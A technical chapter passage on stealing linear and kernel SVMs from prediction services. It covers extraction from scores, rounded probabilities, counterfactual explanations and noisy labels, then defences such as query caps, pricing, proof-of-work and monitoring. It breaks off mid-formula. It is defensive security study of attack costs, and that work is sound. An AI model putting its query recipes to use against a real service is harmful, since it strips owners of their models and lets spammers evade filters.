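A linear SVM combines its support vectors into one list of weights, which hides most of the detail about those training points. A kernel SVM generally can't do this. It classifies an input by comparing it with each support vector, so anyone who gets the model file also gets those points.

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that queries can also expose stored training points. They attacked kernel logistic regression models, which compare each input with stored training examples and return class probabilities. The models classified 64-pixel images of handwritten digits.

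One model stored 20 training images. Each answer contained ten probabilities, one per class, so 5,000 queries gave 50,000 equations. The 1,490 unknowns were the pixels of the stored images and the numbers used to combine them. The researchers started from random images and adjusted them until the probabilities matched the model's. Several of the results recognisably resembled the stored images.

A second model stored all 1,257 training images, but the researchers solved for only ten images. This time the recovered images looked like averages of the training images for each digit. An attacker may learn what a typical member of a class looks like without knowing how many examples the model stores.

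The experiment relied on detailed probabilities, and no prediction service offered kernel logistic regression at the time. A kernel SVM that returned its raw score would have a similar structure and might leak in the same way. The label-only attacks described earlier pose less of a threat, because they retrain a copy on queries the attacker made up, and the copy's support vectors come from those queries.

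Extraction can also reduce the number of queries that other privacy attacks need. In model inversion, the attacker looks for the input that a model assigns most confidently to a class. Earlier researchers had used it to reconstruct faces from a face recognition model of 40 people, with about 20,600 queries per face. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces offline, where direct inversion would have taken about 800,000 queries. That model was linear apart from the final conversion to probabilities. For a two-class linear SVM, inversion reveals nothing beyond the extracted weights, because the highest-scoring input of a given length is the weight vector w rescaled. The weights look like a person only if one class consists of that person's photographs.

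### Recovering the training settings

The constant C is a hyperparameter, a setting that the owner chooses before training, often after trying many values. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) showed how to calculate such settings from a finished model. At the end of training, the gradient of the training objective is zero. If the attacker knows everything in that equation except the hyperparameter, they can solve for it.

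For example, suppose a spam message at (2, 1) and a legitimate one at (1, 2) are the only training points that fall short of their edges, and no point lies exactly on an edge. Then w = C·[(2, 1) − (1, 2)] = C·(1, −1). If the weights are (0.1, −0.1), then C = 0.1.

To recover C, the attacker needs to know the training data, the training method and the weights on their original scale. Labels alone are not enough in this example, because C affects only the scale of the weights if the offset is zero.

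Few outsiders have the training data, so the most plausible attacker is a customer who uploads data to a service that chooses the settings itself and keeps them secret. After the service tunes a model on a small sample, the customer could calculate the setting it chose and reuse that setting on the full dataset. The customer could also find the setting by training with many values of C and comparing the results, so for a linear SVM the attack mostly saves computing time.

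### What the owner loses in fees

A customer who needs N predictions at price p each can pay N·p for them or spend Q·p on the queries needed to copy the model. If copying took no other effort, it would save money once N exceeded Q, whatever the price. Tramèr and colleagues found that with confidence scores, copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, this cost less than $0.10. The 1,600 queries estimated earlier for copying a model with 100 features from labels only would have cost $0.80.

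The price per prediction does matter once the cost of the customer's own work is included. If setting up the attack costs F, copying saves money when N is greater than Q + F/p. If F is $1,000 and each prediction costs $0.0005, the customer must need more than two million predictions before copying saves money. At a hypothetical $0.50 per prediction, the threshold is about 3,600. Owners who sell expensive predictions therefore have the most to lose. Ready-made attack software reduces F, and Tramèr and colleagues published theirs.

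Whoever has the copy can sell it or give it away, so the owner can lose more than one customer's fees. Tramèr and colleagues also describe a risk for services that charge little for training and recover the cost through prediction fees. A user could have the service train a model on a huge dataset, copy the model and stop using the service. The size of the dataset would not increase the number of queries needed, which depends on the number of features.

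However, a copy doesn't update itself. If the owner retrains every month and the boundary moves noticeably, the customer has to copy it again or accept more and more errors. In that case, comparing Q with the number of predictions the customer needs before the next update gives a better idea of the owner's risk.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they reported the weakness to the services. Their results show that copying a model can be very cheap, but not how often customers do it.

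### The dispute over secrecy

Attackers can evade a classifier without extracting its boundary, which is one objection to worrying about extraction. Nelson and colleagues give a search method that does this when the positive region is convex, using on the order of L + √L·n queries, where L is the number of rounds it takes to bracket the lowest cost. They also prove that any method guaranteed to succeed needs at least max(L, n) queries.

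With 100 features and seven rounds, the formula gives about 270 queries to disguise one message, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 1,600 to copy the boundary. An attacker with only one message to disguise therefore has no reason to copy it. By about the sixth message, copying takes fewer queries in total, unless the attacker can reuse what they learned from earlier searches. Preventing extraction thus protects an owner mainly against attackers who want to disguise many messages.

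A more basic objection is that security shouldn't depend on keeping the model secret. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key. An SVM has no separate key to protect, because every answer depends on the weights. The weights are also harder to replace effectively than a key, because retraining on similar data usually gives a similar boundary. Lowd and Meek defend publishing their attack by arguing that owners have to learn a classifier's weaknesses before they can fix them.

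An owner who accepts this can assess how well the SVM would work if its weights were public. For each known spam message, the lowest cost of evasion is |w·x + b| times the smallest value of aᵢ/|wᵢ|. The owner can calculate this for many messages and choose the hardest to evade among equally accurate models. Features that spammers can change easily, such as extra words at the end of a message, will lower this cost.

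Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. They see this as an opportunity to choose a model that is easier to inspect or more robust without losing accuracy.

Secrecy still has some value because the attacker must send queries, which cost money and take time, and which the owner may notice. For a spam filter, where the features are easy to change and the same trick works on millions of messages, even a short delay can be useful. But relying on that delay is unwise if a few hundred queries can end it.

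There are reasons to publish a rule used to make decisions about people. Vidal and Ferry argue that simple models such as scoring systems make errors easier to find and owners easier to hold to account. Their examples of what can go wrong include recruitment tools that discriminated by age and an opaque tool for predicting reoffending that was no more accurate or fair than people without expertise. A linear SVM with a few features is close to a scoring system, since each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per unit.

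When an owner refuses to publish the model, an auditor can use an attacker's methods. Two job applications that differ only in age and get different decisions are a sign witness for age, and they prove that age affects the result. Measuring the other weights would show how much age counts compared with, say, a year of experience. If the weight on age is zero, the auditor would still have to check for closely related features, such as the year of graduation.

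Publishing a rule also makes it easier to game, though the harm varies. If a credit applicant learns that unpaid debt counts heavily and pays some of it off, the lender is harmed little. But if the rule rewards something applicants can fake, such as a job title nobody checks, publishing it will make it less accurate. An owner deciding whether to keep a linear SVM secret should therefore check whether people could change its most heavily weighted features without changing what the SVM is meant to detect.

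## Restricting what each answer reveals

An owner who wants to keep the weights secret can start by limiting what the service returns. Besides a label or a confidence score, some services return a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. The table compares these outputs for an SVM with 100 features and an attacker who wants a precision of 1%. The minimum query counts for coarse scores extend the earlier counting argument, because q answers with k possible values each can distinguish at most k^q boundaries.

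| What the service returns | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Label and nearest input on the boundary, by Euclidean distance | 1 |
| Label and nearest input on the boundary, by total change | 100 or 101 |
| Exact score | 101 |
| Score rounded to two decimals | At least 100 |
| "Low", "medium" or "high" | At least 419 |
| Label only | At least 664, or about 1,600 with the Lowd-Meek procedure |

### Exact scores

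If the service returns w·x + b itself, the attacker can find the parameters by solving linear equations. The two-feature spam filter returns −1 for the input (0, 0), so the offset is −1. It returns −0.2 for (1, 0) and −1.4 for (0, 1), so the weights are −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and −1.4 + 1 = −0.4. Any n + 1 inputs work if their equations are independent, and random inputs almost always give independent equations. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

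These weights are on their original scale, so the attacker can also work out the margin and has the information needed for the hyperparameter and deletion attacks.

Converting the score into a probability doesn't help if the attacker can undo the conversion. The logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) can be inverted to give s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The filter would give (0, 0) a spam probability of 26.9%, and computing ln(0.269/0.731) recovers the score of −1. Tramèr and colleagues used this equation against the two-class logistic regressions that took 41 queries on average. Their copies agreed with the originals on every label tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

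An SVM's owner usually fits the probability curve separately, as p = 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)), where A and B are constants chosen to match the data. The attacker then gets As + B from each answer. This is still linear in x, so n + 1 answers give the weights multiplied by A, and the scale stays hidden. The offset may also be wrong, because if the service switches labels at s = 0 and B isn't zero, the switch happens at a probability other than 50%. The attacker can find that probability with one bisection search between a positive and a negative input, and use it to correct the offset.

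Some services make the equations easier to solve by accepting incomplete inputs. When Tramèr and colleagues tested Amazon's service, it treated the encoded values of any missing feature as zero, so a query that supplied only one feature isolated that feature's weight. They copied a model of US census data for $0.15 in about two and a half minutes, including the queries to find the bin edges, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Refusing incomplete inputs removes this shortcut with little inconvenience to most customers.

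Removing the scores altogether is more effective. The Lowd-Meek procedure needed about 2,050 label queries on average for the same kind of model, 50 times as many as solving the equations. For models with more than two classes, the increase was about a hundredfold, from 260 queries to 26,000. But 2,050 queries cost only $0.21 at Amazon's price, so the attack is slower but still cheap. Customers who need the scores to rank cases or pick out doubtful ones for human review also lose them.

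### Rounded scores

Rounding the class probabilities a model returns keeps some of their usefulness. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding to between two and five decimals on softmax models, a form of logistic regression for more than two classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, and BigML's service already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three made the copied models less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than copies made by adaptive retraining on labels alone.

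A softmax model returns several probabilities per query and a two-class SVM only one, so the figures may not carry over exactly. The spam filter suggests that the conclusion does. Suppose it returns logistic probabilities rounded to two decimals:

| Input | True score | Rounded probability | Score the attacker infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.201 |
| (3, 1) | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
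| (2, 2) | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.201 |

After three queries, the differences give weights of about (0.794, −0.401), a quarter of a degree from the true direction. The attacker does best with inputs whose probability is near 50%, where a rounding error of 0.005 changes the inferred score by only 0.02, compared with about 0.5 at 99%.

Rounding to one decimal hides more. The filter would return 0.5 for both (2, 1) and (2, 2), so the weight on familiar names would appear to be zero. The attacker can take a larger step, since (2, 4) returns 0.3, or bisect to the exact point where the rounded value changes. At the switch from 0.5 to 0.6 the true probability is 0.55, so every such switch gives an exact equation, just as a label flip does. Rounding therefore reduces how much the attacker learns per query, but not the precision they can eventually reach.

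### Counterfactual explanations

A lender that rejects an application may tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome. If the lender measures the size of a change by Euclidean distance, one such explanation can reveal the whole boundary.

Suppose the spam filter explains its decisions in this way. A sender submits (3, 1), and the filter labels it spam and returns (2, 1.5), the nearest input on the boundary. The change, (−1, 0.5), is the shortest move to the boundary, so it points in the opposite direction to w, and the sender can take (1, −0.5) as the weights. The boundary passes through (2, 1.5), so the offset is −(2 − 0.5 × 1.5) = −1.25. These weights and this offset are the filter's parameters divided by 0.8. The calculation would be the same with 1,000 features.

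Otto and colleagues prove that one explanation is enough to recover the boundary under any distance that is differentiable everywhere except at zero. The set of inputs within a given distance of x expands as that distance grows, until it touches the boundary. If the set has a smooth surface, like a ball, only one flat boundary can touch it at a given point without cutting into it. The gradient of the distance at that point gives the boundary's direction. The attacker also needs one label to know which side is positive, but a service that explains a decision will normally state the decision too.

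The ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all features, is not differentiable everywhere. With two features, the inputs within a given ℓ1 distance form a diamond, and the diamond usually touches the boundary at a corner. Many lines can pass through a corner without entering the diamond. For the message at (3, 1), the explanation would be (1.75, 1), or 1.25 fewer links. The sender learns one point on the boundary and the sign of the weight on links, and also learns that the weight on names is no larger in absolute value. With the weight on links set to 1, any weight on names between −1 and 1 would fit.

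Under the ℓ∞ distance, which counts only the largest change to any one feature, the nearest boundary point to (3, 1) is about (2.17, 1.83), because moving both features by the same amount keeps the largest change as small as possible. This reveals the sign of each weight but not the weights' relative sizes.

For distances of this kind, Otto and colleagues give a procedure that normally takes n + 1 explanations. The attacker uses the first to learn the direction in which explanations move an input, then requests explanations for n independent inputs, one of which lies along that direction. The direction can be the same for every input. The results give enough independent points on the boundary to solve for w and b. Otto and colleagues prove that n + 1 explanations suffice, but not that they are always necessary.

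Under ℓ1, n queries are enough. If one feature has the largest weight, every explanation changes only that feature, to the exact value where the label would flip, so a single query gives the attacker the result of a perfect line search. After the first explanation, they can change each of the other features in turn by one unit and see how far the crossing moves, as in the method based on Krivcenko and colleagues' height function. For the message at (3, 2), the explanation is (2.25, 2). Adding one familiar name has moved the crossing from 1.75 links to 2.25, so the weight of a familiar name is −0.5 times that of a link.

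An owner can also return robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough beyond the boundary that small changes don't reverse the decision again. Otto and colleagues show that under a differentiable distance, an attacker who knows the safety distance needs only one robust counterfactual and one label to recover the boundary. If the filter adds a Euclidean safety distance of 0.5, it returns about (1.55, 1.72) for the message at (3, 1). The attacker moves back 0.5 along the same line to reach the boundary at (2, 1.5). An attacker who doesn't know the safety distance can find this point by bisecting between the submitted message and the returned one, using perhaps ten label queries.

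Under a distance such as ℓ1, the attacker needs at most n + 1 robust counterfactuals and the same number of labels. The extra label queries add little privacy because most services return the label with the explanation anyway, though Otto and colleagues describe them as an added layer of privacy. The choice of distance matters much more, since it can raise the number of explanations needed from one to 100. Even so, 100 queries is well below the minimum for an attacker who sees only labels.

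These results assume that the service finds the true nearest point and that every feature can take any value. Real services often use approximate methods, and their explanations may leave out features that a person can't change, such as age. An attacker can still recover each omitted feature's weight with one additional query, by resubmitting an earlier application with only that feature changed and comparing the explanations. Rounding the suggested changes is also a weak protection, because the attacker can submit inputs far from the boundary, for which the suggested changes are large and the rounding error is relatively small.

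An explanation that included the feature to change but not the amount would reveal far less. Under ℓ1, however, nearly all applicants would be given the same feature to change, so they would learn little from the explanation either.

### Encrypted prediction

Some prediction services use secure multi-party computation, in which the customer and the server calculate the answer together without the server seeing the input or the customer seeing the model. This keeps a patient's medical data private, for example, and stops an eavesdropper from copying the weights in transit. But the customer still receives the answer, which reveals as much about the weights as it would without this protection.

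Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated this on a system that locates people inside a building. The system used support vector regression, a relative of the SVM that returns a number instead of a class, and ran it under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. They extracted a highly accurate copy with 854 queries, and estimated that the attack would cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices and take seven minutes over the internet.

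A regression model has to return a number, so its owner can't restrict it to labels. The owner of an encrypted SVM can have the protocol reveal only the sign of w·x + b, but the extra comparison slows the encrypted calculation, and the attacker can still use the label-only methods. Encryption can also make an attack harder to notice, because the server can't see which inputs the customer submits.

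### Random errors in the labels

An owner can also return answers that are sometimes wrong. Suppose the service flips each label with a probability of 10%, independently each time. The attacker can submit each input five times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.86%.

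An attack that depends on 900 correct answers needs a lower error rate. Repeating each input 17 times reduces the chance that any of the 900 majority labels is wrong to about 1%, and takes 15,300 queries in total. Repeating each input only until one label leads by five answers takes fewer queries, an average of 6.25 per input or about 5,600 in all. The leading label is then wrong for about one input in 59,000.

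Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that majority voting defeats any defence of this kind if the chance of a wrong label stays below one half for every input. If an attack takes q queries without noise and the highest flip rate is ρ, then (8/(1 − 2ρ)²)·ln(q/δ) repeats per query are enough, where δ is the added chance of failure that the attacker accepts. At a 10% flip rate, with q = 900 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 143 repeats, far more than the 17 needed in practice. The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² becomes large only as ρ approaches one half, so the owner could force the attacker to make many more queries only by giving honest customers almost no information.

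At a flip rate of 40%, an attacker who repeats each query until one label leads by 28 would need about 126,000 queries to get 900 reliable answers. A method designed for noise needs fewer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used dimension coupling, which searches one plane at a time, to extract the 64-feature digits model at this flip rate with 36,546 queries. This would have cost $3.65, compared with $0.09 for the 900 queries without noise. The noiseless attack used a different algorithm, the ellipsoid method, so noise may not account for the whole fortyfold increase. The attacker also knew the flip rate in advance. Still, $3.65 is a small sum, and a service that gave wrong answers 40% of the time would be of little use to customers.

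An owner can make majority voting harder by always returning the same answer to the same input, so that repeating a query gives the attacker nothing new. The service doesn't need to store past answers, because it can calculate whether to flip a label from the input and a secret key.

With continuous features, the attacker can instead submit several almost identical inputs. Changing the number of links per hundred words from 2 to 2.000001 hardly changes the score, but it creates a new input with its own random error. The owner can respond by rounding inputs before deciding whether to flip the answer, so that all inputs within a small cell share the same error. The attacker then has to spread the repeats over several cells, which makes the result less precise unless they move parallel to the boundary. They can do this by changing features they already know have little or no weight. With yes-or-no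 features, an attacker can add irrelevant words to a message to create new inputs with nearly the same score.

Fixed errors also harm honest users, who can't detect a wrong label by asking again because they will get the same label every time.

### Noise near the boundary

Most queries in a line search are close to the boundary, while most genuine inputs are further away. A defence that introduces errors near the boundary should therefore harm attackers more than customers.

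In 2014, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, who also developed the ellipsoid attack, proposed a randomised SVM that works this way. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it, training produces a multivariate Gaussian distribution of weight vectors instead of a single vector. Its mean μ and covariance Σ are chosen so that any vector drawn from it classifies accurately. The service draws a new vector for every query and returns the label that this vector gives.

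For an input x, with the offset included as an extra weight, the randomly drawn score has mean μ·x and variance xᵀΣx. The chance that the label differs from that of the average vector is therefore Φ(−|μ·x|/√(xᵀΣx)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Suppose the spam filter's parameters (0.8, −0.4, −1) are the mean, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1:

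| Message | Average score | Chance of the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0.1% |
| (2, 1) | 0.2 | 21% |
| (2, 1.5) | 0 | 50% |

As a bisection approaches the boundary, the randomised answers become almost equally likely to be right or wrong. Each halving of the distance roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed for a reliable majority. Locating the boundary to within ε therefore takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², compared with log(1/ε) when answers are not randomised.

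Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the defence against active learning attacks on 15 public datasets. The attackers' error was typically ten times what it was against a fixed SVM, with or without independent noise added to its scores, and the researchers reported no notable loss of accuracy for honest users. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried two newer attacks, the ellipsoid method and dimension coupling, and neither recovered the model. On the inputs that dimension coupling submitted, the labels were wrong close to half the time on average.

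They then found an attack that works by avoiding the boundary. It takes the boundary to pass through the origin, which the attacker can arrange with the constant feature described earlier:

1. The attacker submits inputs in random directions, all chosen in advance.
2. If the label is negative, they reverse the input's sign, so that every recorded vector points towards the positive side.
3. They add up the recorded vectors and use the direction of the sum as their estimate of w.

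When the recorded vectors are summed, their components perpendicular to w point in all directions and largely cancel out, while their components along w add up. The random weights have little effect on the sum's direction, because each label comes from a slightly different SVM and the sum averages the SVMs' directions.

The attack is inefficient. Without noise, the sum after m queries has a component of about 0.8m/√n along w and one of about √m perpendicular to it, so reducing the angle between them to ε takes roughly 1.6n/ε² queries. For 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is 1.6 million queries, compared with a minimum of 664 against an SVM without the defence. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments, reaching an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, and reaching about 0.001 took around ten million. At Amazon's price, 10,000 queries would cost $1 and ten million would cost $1,000.

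With this defence, a precise copy takes far more queries, but the defence does little to protect a spam filter. An error of 0.1 is an angle of about 6 degrees, which makes a spammer's move across the boundary only about 0.5% longer. A spammer may not need a copy at all. The message at (2, 1) counts as spam on average, but the filter lets it through about one time in five, so the spammer can keep resending it. A rejected loan applicant near the boundary could likewise reapply. Drawing the weights once per input instead of once per query would stop identical retries from working, though slightly altered inputs would still get new draws.

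In 2019, Zheng and colleagues proposed a boundary differential privacy layer, another defence that concentrates noise near the boundary. Differential privacy limits how much a secret can affect the probability of any output. In a simple version of the layer, the secret is the true label of an input within a distance Δ of the boundary. The layer returns that label with probability e^η/(1 + e^η), where a smaller η means more privacy, and returns the opposite label otherwise. For inputs outside this zone, it always returns the true label.

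With η = 0.5, the answer to an input inside the zone is correct 62% of the time and shifts the odds between the two labels by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. If the layer drew new noise for every query, ten identical answers to the same input could shift the odds by a factor of 148, so the layer needs to give the same answer whenever an input is repeated. If 2% of honest users' inputs fall inside the zone, the layer mislabels about 0.8% of all their inputs.

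For a linear SVM, the shape of the zone limits the protection. An attacker who can locate the boundary only to within Δ can still choose two crossings a long distance L apart, and the error in the boundary's direction is then at most about 2Δ/L radians. With Δ = 0.1 and crossings 10 units apart, the error is at most about 1 degree. The attacker can also look for the two edges of the zone, where groups of neighbouring inputs start to get inconsistent labels. The edges are parallel to the boundary and equally far from it, so the boundary lies halfway between them. This argument applies to the simple version above, and a more elaborate layer might hide its edges better. Restricting the range of the features also helps the owner, because it limits L.

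### Differentially private training

Training a model with differential privacy does not make it harder to copy. Differential privacy protects the training records by requiring that adding or removing any one of them changes the probability of any resulting model by no more than a set factor. For an SVM, the owner can achieve this by adding random noise to the weights after training. The service then answers every query with the same noisy weights, which an attacker can recover as easily as any others.

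Tramèr and colleagues use a simple example to illustrate that keeping training data private does not protect a model's parameters. Their learning algorithm discards its training data and sets every weight to zero. It is perfectly private because no record affects the model, but anyone who sees the scores can recover the parameters by solving equations.

Private training does limit what an attacker can learn from the copy. With enough noise on every weight, even a surname that never occurred in the training messages would have a non-zero weight, so a non-zero weight would no longer reveal that a rare word had occurred. The noise also hides the small difference that deleting one record makes, if the owner adds new noise after retraining. It reduces accuracy somewhat, but usually by less when the training set is large.

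Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to the model's parameters instead, so that an attacker couldn't use an answer to tell two similar weight vectors apart. They leave open how to do this and how much privacy it would provide. Two similar weight vectors disagree only about inputs near the boundary, so only those answers need noise. But each such answer adds to the privacy loss. In the simplest accounting, the values of η add up, so keeping the total at 1 across 1,000 of these answers requires η = 0.001 for each. The service would then be right about inputs near the boundary 50.03% of the time.

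## Limiting and monitoring queries

Even an attacker who sees only labels can copy a linear SVM with a few hundred to a few thousand queries. The model's owner can limit how many labels each user gets, make labels more expensive, or look for users whose queries resemble an attack.

### Setting a cap

To choose a cap, the owner needs to know how many queries an attack takes and decide how long the cap should make it last. An attack that uses k queries per parameter needs k(n + 1) queries in total. If the attacker has A accounts and each can send c queries a day, the attack takes k(n + 1)/(cA) days.

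A careful run of the Lowd-Meek procedure uses about 50 queries per parameter, or 5,050 for an SVM with 100 features (101 parameters). Under a cap of 500 queries a day per account, an attacker with one account finishes on the eleventh day, but eleven accounts reduce that to one day. Recovering the boundary to 1% precision takes only about 1,600 queries, or four days with one account, and the theoretical minimum of 664 takes two days. If the service returns exact scores, the attacker needs only 101 queries, so the cap has no effect.

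A daily cap on queries only slows the attack, because labels from earlier days remain useful. To make 5,050 queries take about a year, the owner would have to allow no more than 14 a day. For 664 queries, the limit would have to be below two a day.

A cap on the total number of queries limits how much an attacker can learn. The earlier counting argument can be solved for the smallest error that any label-only method can guarantee with a given number of queries. The table lists this error for 100 features and a boundary through the origin, with the share of wrong labels calculated for Gaussian inputs.

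| Total labels | Smallest guaranteed angle | Share of labels wrong | Extra length of an evasive move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29° | 16% | 14% |
| 200 | 14° | 8% | 3% |
| 500 | 1.7° | 1% | 0.05% |
| 664 | 0.6° | 0.3% | 0.005% |

An owner should take these limits seriously, because the ellipsoid method needed only 3% to 7% more queries than the minimum in the experiments described earlier. A total of 200 labels would be too few for a customer who wants to replace the service, but might be enough for a spammer.

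Caps are least useful for SVMs with few features. With ten features, an attacker needs at least 61 queries to locate the boundary to 1% precision, and even an attack that uses 50 queries per parameter needs only 550. A business that classifies 500 transactions a day exceeds that in two days, so any cap low enough to stop the attacker would also block this customer.

A daily query limit delays an attacker longer when the classifier uses a long list of yes-or-no features. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed 9,000 queries to get one message past the maximum entropy filter, even with a short word list. At 500 queries a day, that would take 18 days.

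### Multiple accounts

An attacker can get around a daily cap on queries per account by opening more accounts, so the cap is only as strong as the checks on opening them. Identity checks make extra accounts more expensive, but they add little to the cost of a slow attack that uses only one. If a false account costs $20, an attack that uses eleven accounts to finish in one day costs $220 in accounts, far more than the queries themselves. The same attack costs $20 in accounts if it runs from one account over eleven days.

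The owner can also apply one cap to all accounts that share a payment card or a company. This catches careless attackers, but it penalises customers with many employees. It also fails if the attackers are separate people who pool their answers.

### Charging more per query

Prices for predictions have been too low to deter attackers. 5,050 queries cost $0.51 at Amazon's price and $2.53 at the $0.0005 per prediction that Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed for Microsoft. Google charged by the hour for each machine, so an attacker could send more queries at no extra charge until the machine reached capacity.

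Raising the price per query enough to deter extraction would drive away honest customers. For 5,050 queries to cost $1,000, each would have to cost about 20 cents. A customer who needs 100,000 predictions a month would then pay about $20,000, compared with $10 at Amazon's price.

The owner could instead raise the price for users who have already learned a lot about the model. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, suggest this as one use for their monitor, which estimates how much of a model each user could reconstruct. (MLaaS stands for "machine learning as a service".) But honest users who send many queries also learn a lot, so they would pay the higher price too.

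### Charging in computing time

A service can also require a proof of work, a puzzle that the user's computer has to solve before it receives an answer. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, use a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random:

1. The server sends a random text and a number k.
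2. The user's computer tries different endings for the text until the hash begins with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work.
3. The server checks the solution by computing a single hash, then releases the answer.

The number of zeros depends on how much the user's queries seem to reveal. The owner estimates this by training between 50 and 250 models on the training data and having them vote on each query. The more the models disagree on a query, the more it adds to the user's running total. The server compares this total with the one expected from an honest user who has sent the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

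Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on neural networks that classify images. Honest users, who sent new images of the kind the network was meant to classify, waited 3% to 23% longer in total. Attackers who sent unrelated photographs waited between 40 and nearly 300 times as long. For example, an attacker's 10,000 queries to the network for handwritten digits took almost six hours instead of 74 seconds.

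But the puzzles only slightly slowed attackers who had ordinary images. One such attack copied the digit classifier with 99.5% accuracy using 8,000 queries, and the puzzles increased its querying time from 59 seconds to 67. The defence therefore most slows attackers who have no realistic data.

Line-search queries on a linear SVM would probably require a lot of computation under this scheme, because models trained on different parts of the data tend to disagree near the boundary. However, the attack needs so few queries that the extra computation hardly matters. The six-hour attack on the digit classifier took about two seconds per query. At that rate, 5,050 queries take three hours on one computer and 664 take less than 25 minutes. The owner would need much harder puzzles, and an honest customer with many borderline cases would have to solve them too.

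The total is also kept separately for each user, so Dziedzic and colleagues propose pricing each query by its own content when attackers may have several accounts. They left testing this to future work.

### Retraining to make a copy stale

Retraining moves the boundary, which makes an old copy less accurate. An exact copy of the old SVM differs from the new one on exactly the inputs whose labels changed. The copy can therefore lose accuracy only as fast as the service changes its answers to honest customers.

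Accuracy limits how far the boundary can move between versions. If the old and new SVMs each misclassify at most 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, because at least one is wrong wherever they differ. A copy of the old SVM therefore agrees with the new one on at least 90% of inputs. For Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin, 10% disagreement means the boundaries are 18 degrees apart, so a spammer using the old copy has to move a message only 5% further to cross the new boundary. The old copy may do much worse if the true distinction between the classes has changed, as when spammers switch to new products.

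Retraining disrupts an attack more if it happens while the attack is still under way, because the attacker's labels then come from two different boundaries. A bisection may converge on a point that is not on the new boundary. With weekly retraining and a cap of 500 queries a day, one account can get 3,500 labels from each version of the model, which is too few for the 5,050-query attack but more than five times the theoretical minimum.

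The attacker can also start from the old copy. If retraining turns the boundary by 5 degrees, the minimum number of queries needed to restore a precision of 0.01 radians falls from 664 to about 310, because the attacker only has to search directions near the old one. Frequent small updates alone are therefore a weak defence.

### Measuring what a user has learned

Caps and prices treat all queries alike, whereas a monitor looks for patterns in them. One monitor, which Kesarwani and colleagues designed for decision trees, estimates how much of the model the answers a user has received already determine. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests into regions called leaves, each with a single label.

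One version of the monitor trains a tree on each user's queries and answers, then uses information gain to measure how well the tree separates the classes in a validation set supplied by the owner. A tree's information gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the groups into which the tree divides it. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of inputs in class i. It is zero when all the inputs in a group belong to one class and highest when the classes are equally common. The user's extraction status is the information gain of the user's tree as a percentage of that of the owner's tree.

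Suppose half of the validation messages are spam, so their entropy is 1 bit, and the owner's tree separates them perfectly. If a user's tree splits them into two equal groups that are each 90% pure, the average entropy within the groups is 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits, and the extraction status is 53%.

The other version needs less storage. For each leaf, it records only the lowest and highest values of every feature among the user's queries. These ranges form a box, and the monitor compares the box's volume with that of the leaf's region. If a user's queries span half of a leaf's range in each of two features, they cover a quarter of that leaf.

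Kesarwani and colleagues tested both versions on decision trees trained on four public datasets and hosted by BigML. Their simulated attackers sent either random queries or queries from Tramèr and colleagues' attack on decision trees. In one test of the box version, ten attackers each sent 1,000 queries. The best-informed attacker had a status of 28%, the three best-informed together had 51%, and the five best-informed together had 69%.

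Checking every possible group of users soon becomes impractical, since a service with 1,000 users has about 8 trillion groups of five. The monitor therefore starts with the best-informed user and keeps adding whichever user raises the status most, which takes about 5,000 comparisons. This at least approximately addresses the problem of users pooling their answers.

The researchers did not report how often the monitor would detect attackers or wrongly flag honest users, and they did not test linear models. The boxes would not suit a linear SVM with many features, because a user who covered 95% of the range of each of 100 features would cover only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the volume.

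For a linear SVM, the owner could instead use the same linear program as attackers, from Otto and colleagues, to find the share of validation inputs whose labels a user's earlier answers already determine. That share would serve as the extraction status. If users get exact scores, though, the warning would come too late, because on a model with 100 features the share stays near zero for the first 100 queries and jumps to 100% at the 101st.

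### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes a monitor that examines how a user's queries are spaced rather than what the user has learned. For each new query, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label, comparing against only a selected subset to save time. The reasoning is that distances between ordinary inputs roughly follow a normal distribution, while an attacker's constructed inputs, such as the halving steps of a line search, produce unusual clusters of distances.

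The monitor tests this with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²

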